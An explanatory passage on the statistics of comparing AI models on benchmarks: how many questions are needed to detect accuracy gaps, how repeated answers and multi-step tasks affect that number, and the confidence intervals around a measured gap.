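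Miller similarly estimates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, assuming moderately correlated scores and no randomness in the models' answers. When answers do vary, asking each question several times makes smaller gaps detectable. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, even unlimited repetition would reduce it only to 6.6, because the choice of questions still adds random error.

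Using longer tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to tell two models apart without reducing the total number of steps. If each model is tested on a separate sample, distinguishing 98% accuracy per step from 99% takes about 2,300 single steps per model. If errors simply compound, the models would succeed on 67% and 82% of twenty-step tasks, and about 130 tasks per model would be enough, but that is still about 2,600 steps.

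Well-chosen questions can reduce the number needed far more. About 15 questions like the well-matched one in the table would separate those two models, compared with about 660 easy ones. But the 15 would show only that the models differ on questions of that kind, and they would be very weak evidence even of that if the testers had picked them by looking at the same two models' answers.

With 1,300 shared questions and the same rate of disagreement, the 95% interval extends about 2.1 points either side of the measured gap. A measured lead of three points would mean a true lead of between 0.9 and 5.1 points. An exact tie would be evidence against a three-point advantage for either model, because the interval would run from −2.1 to 2.1.
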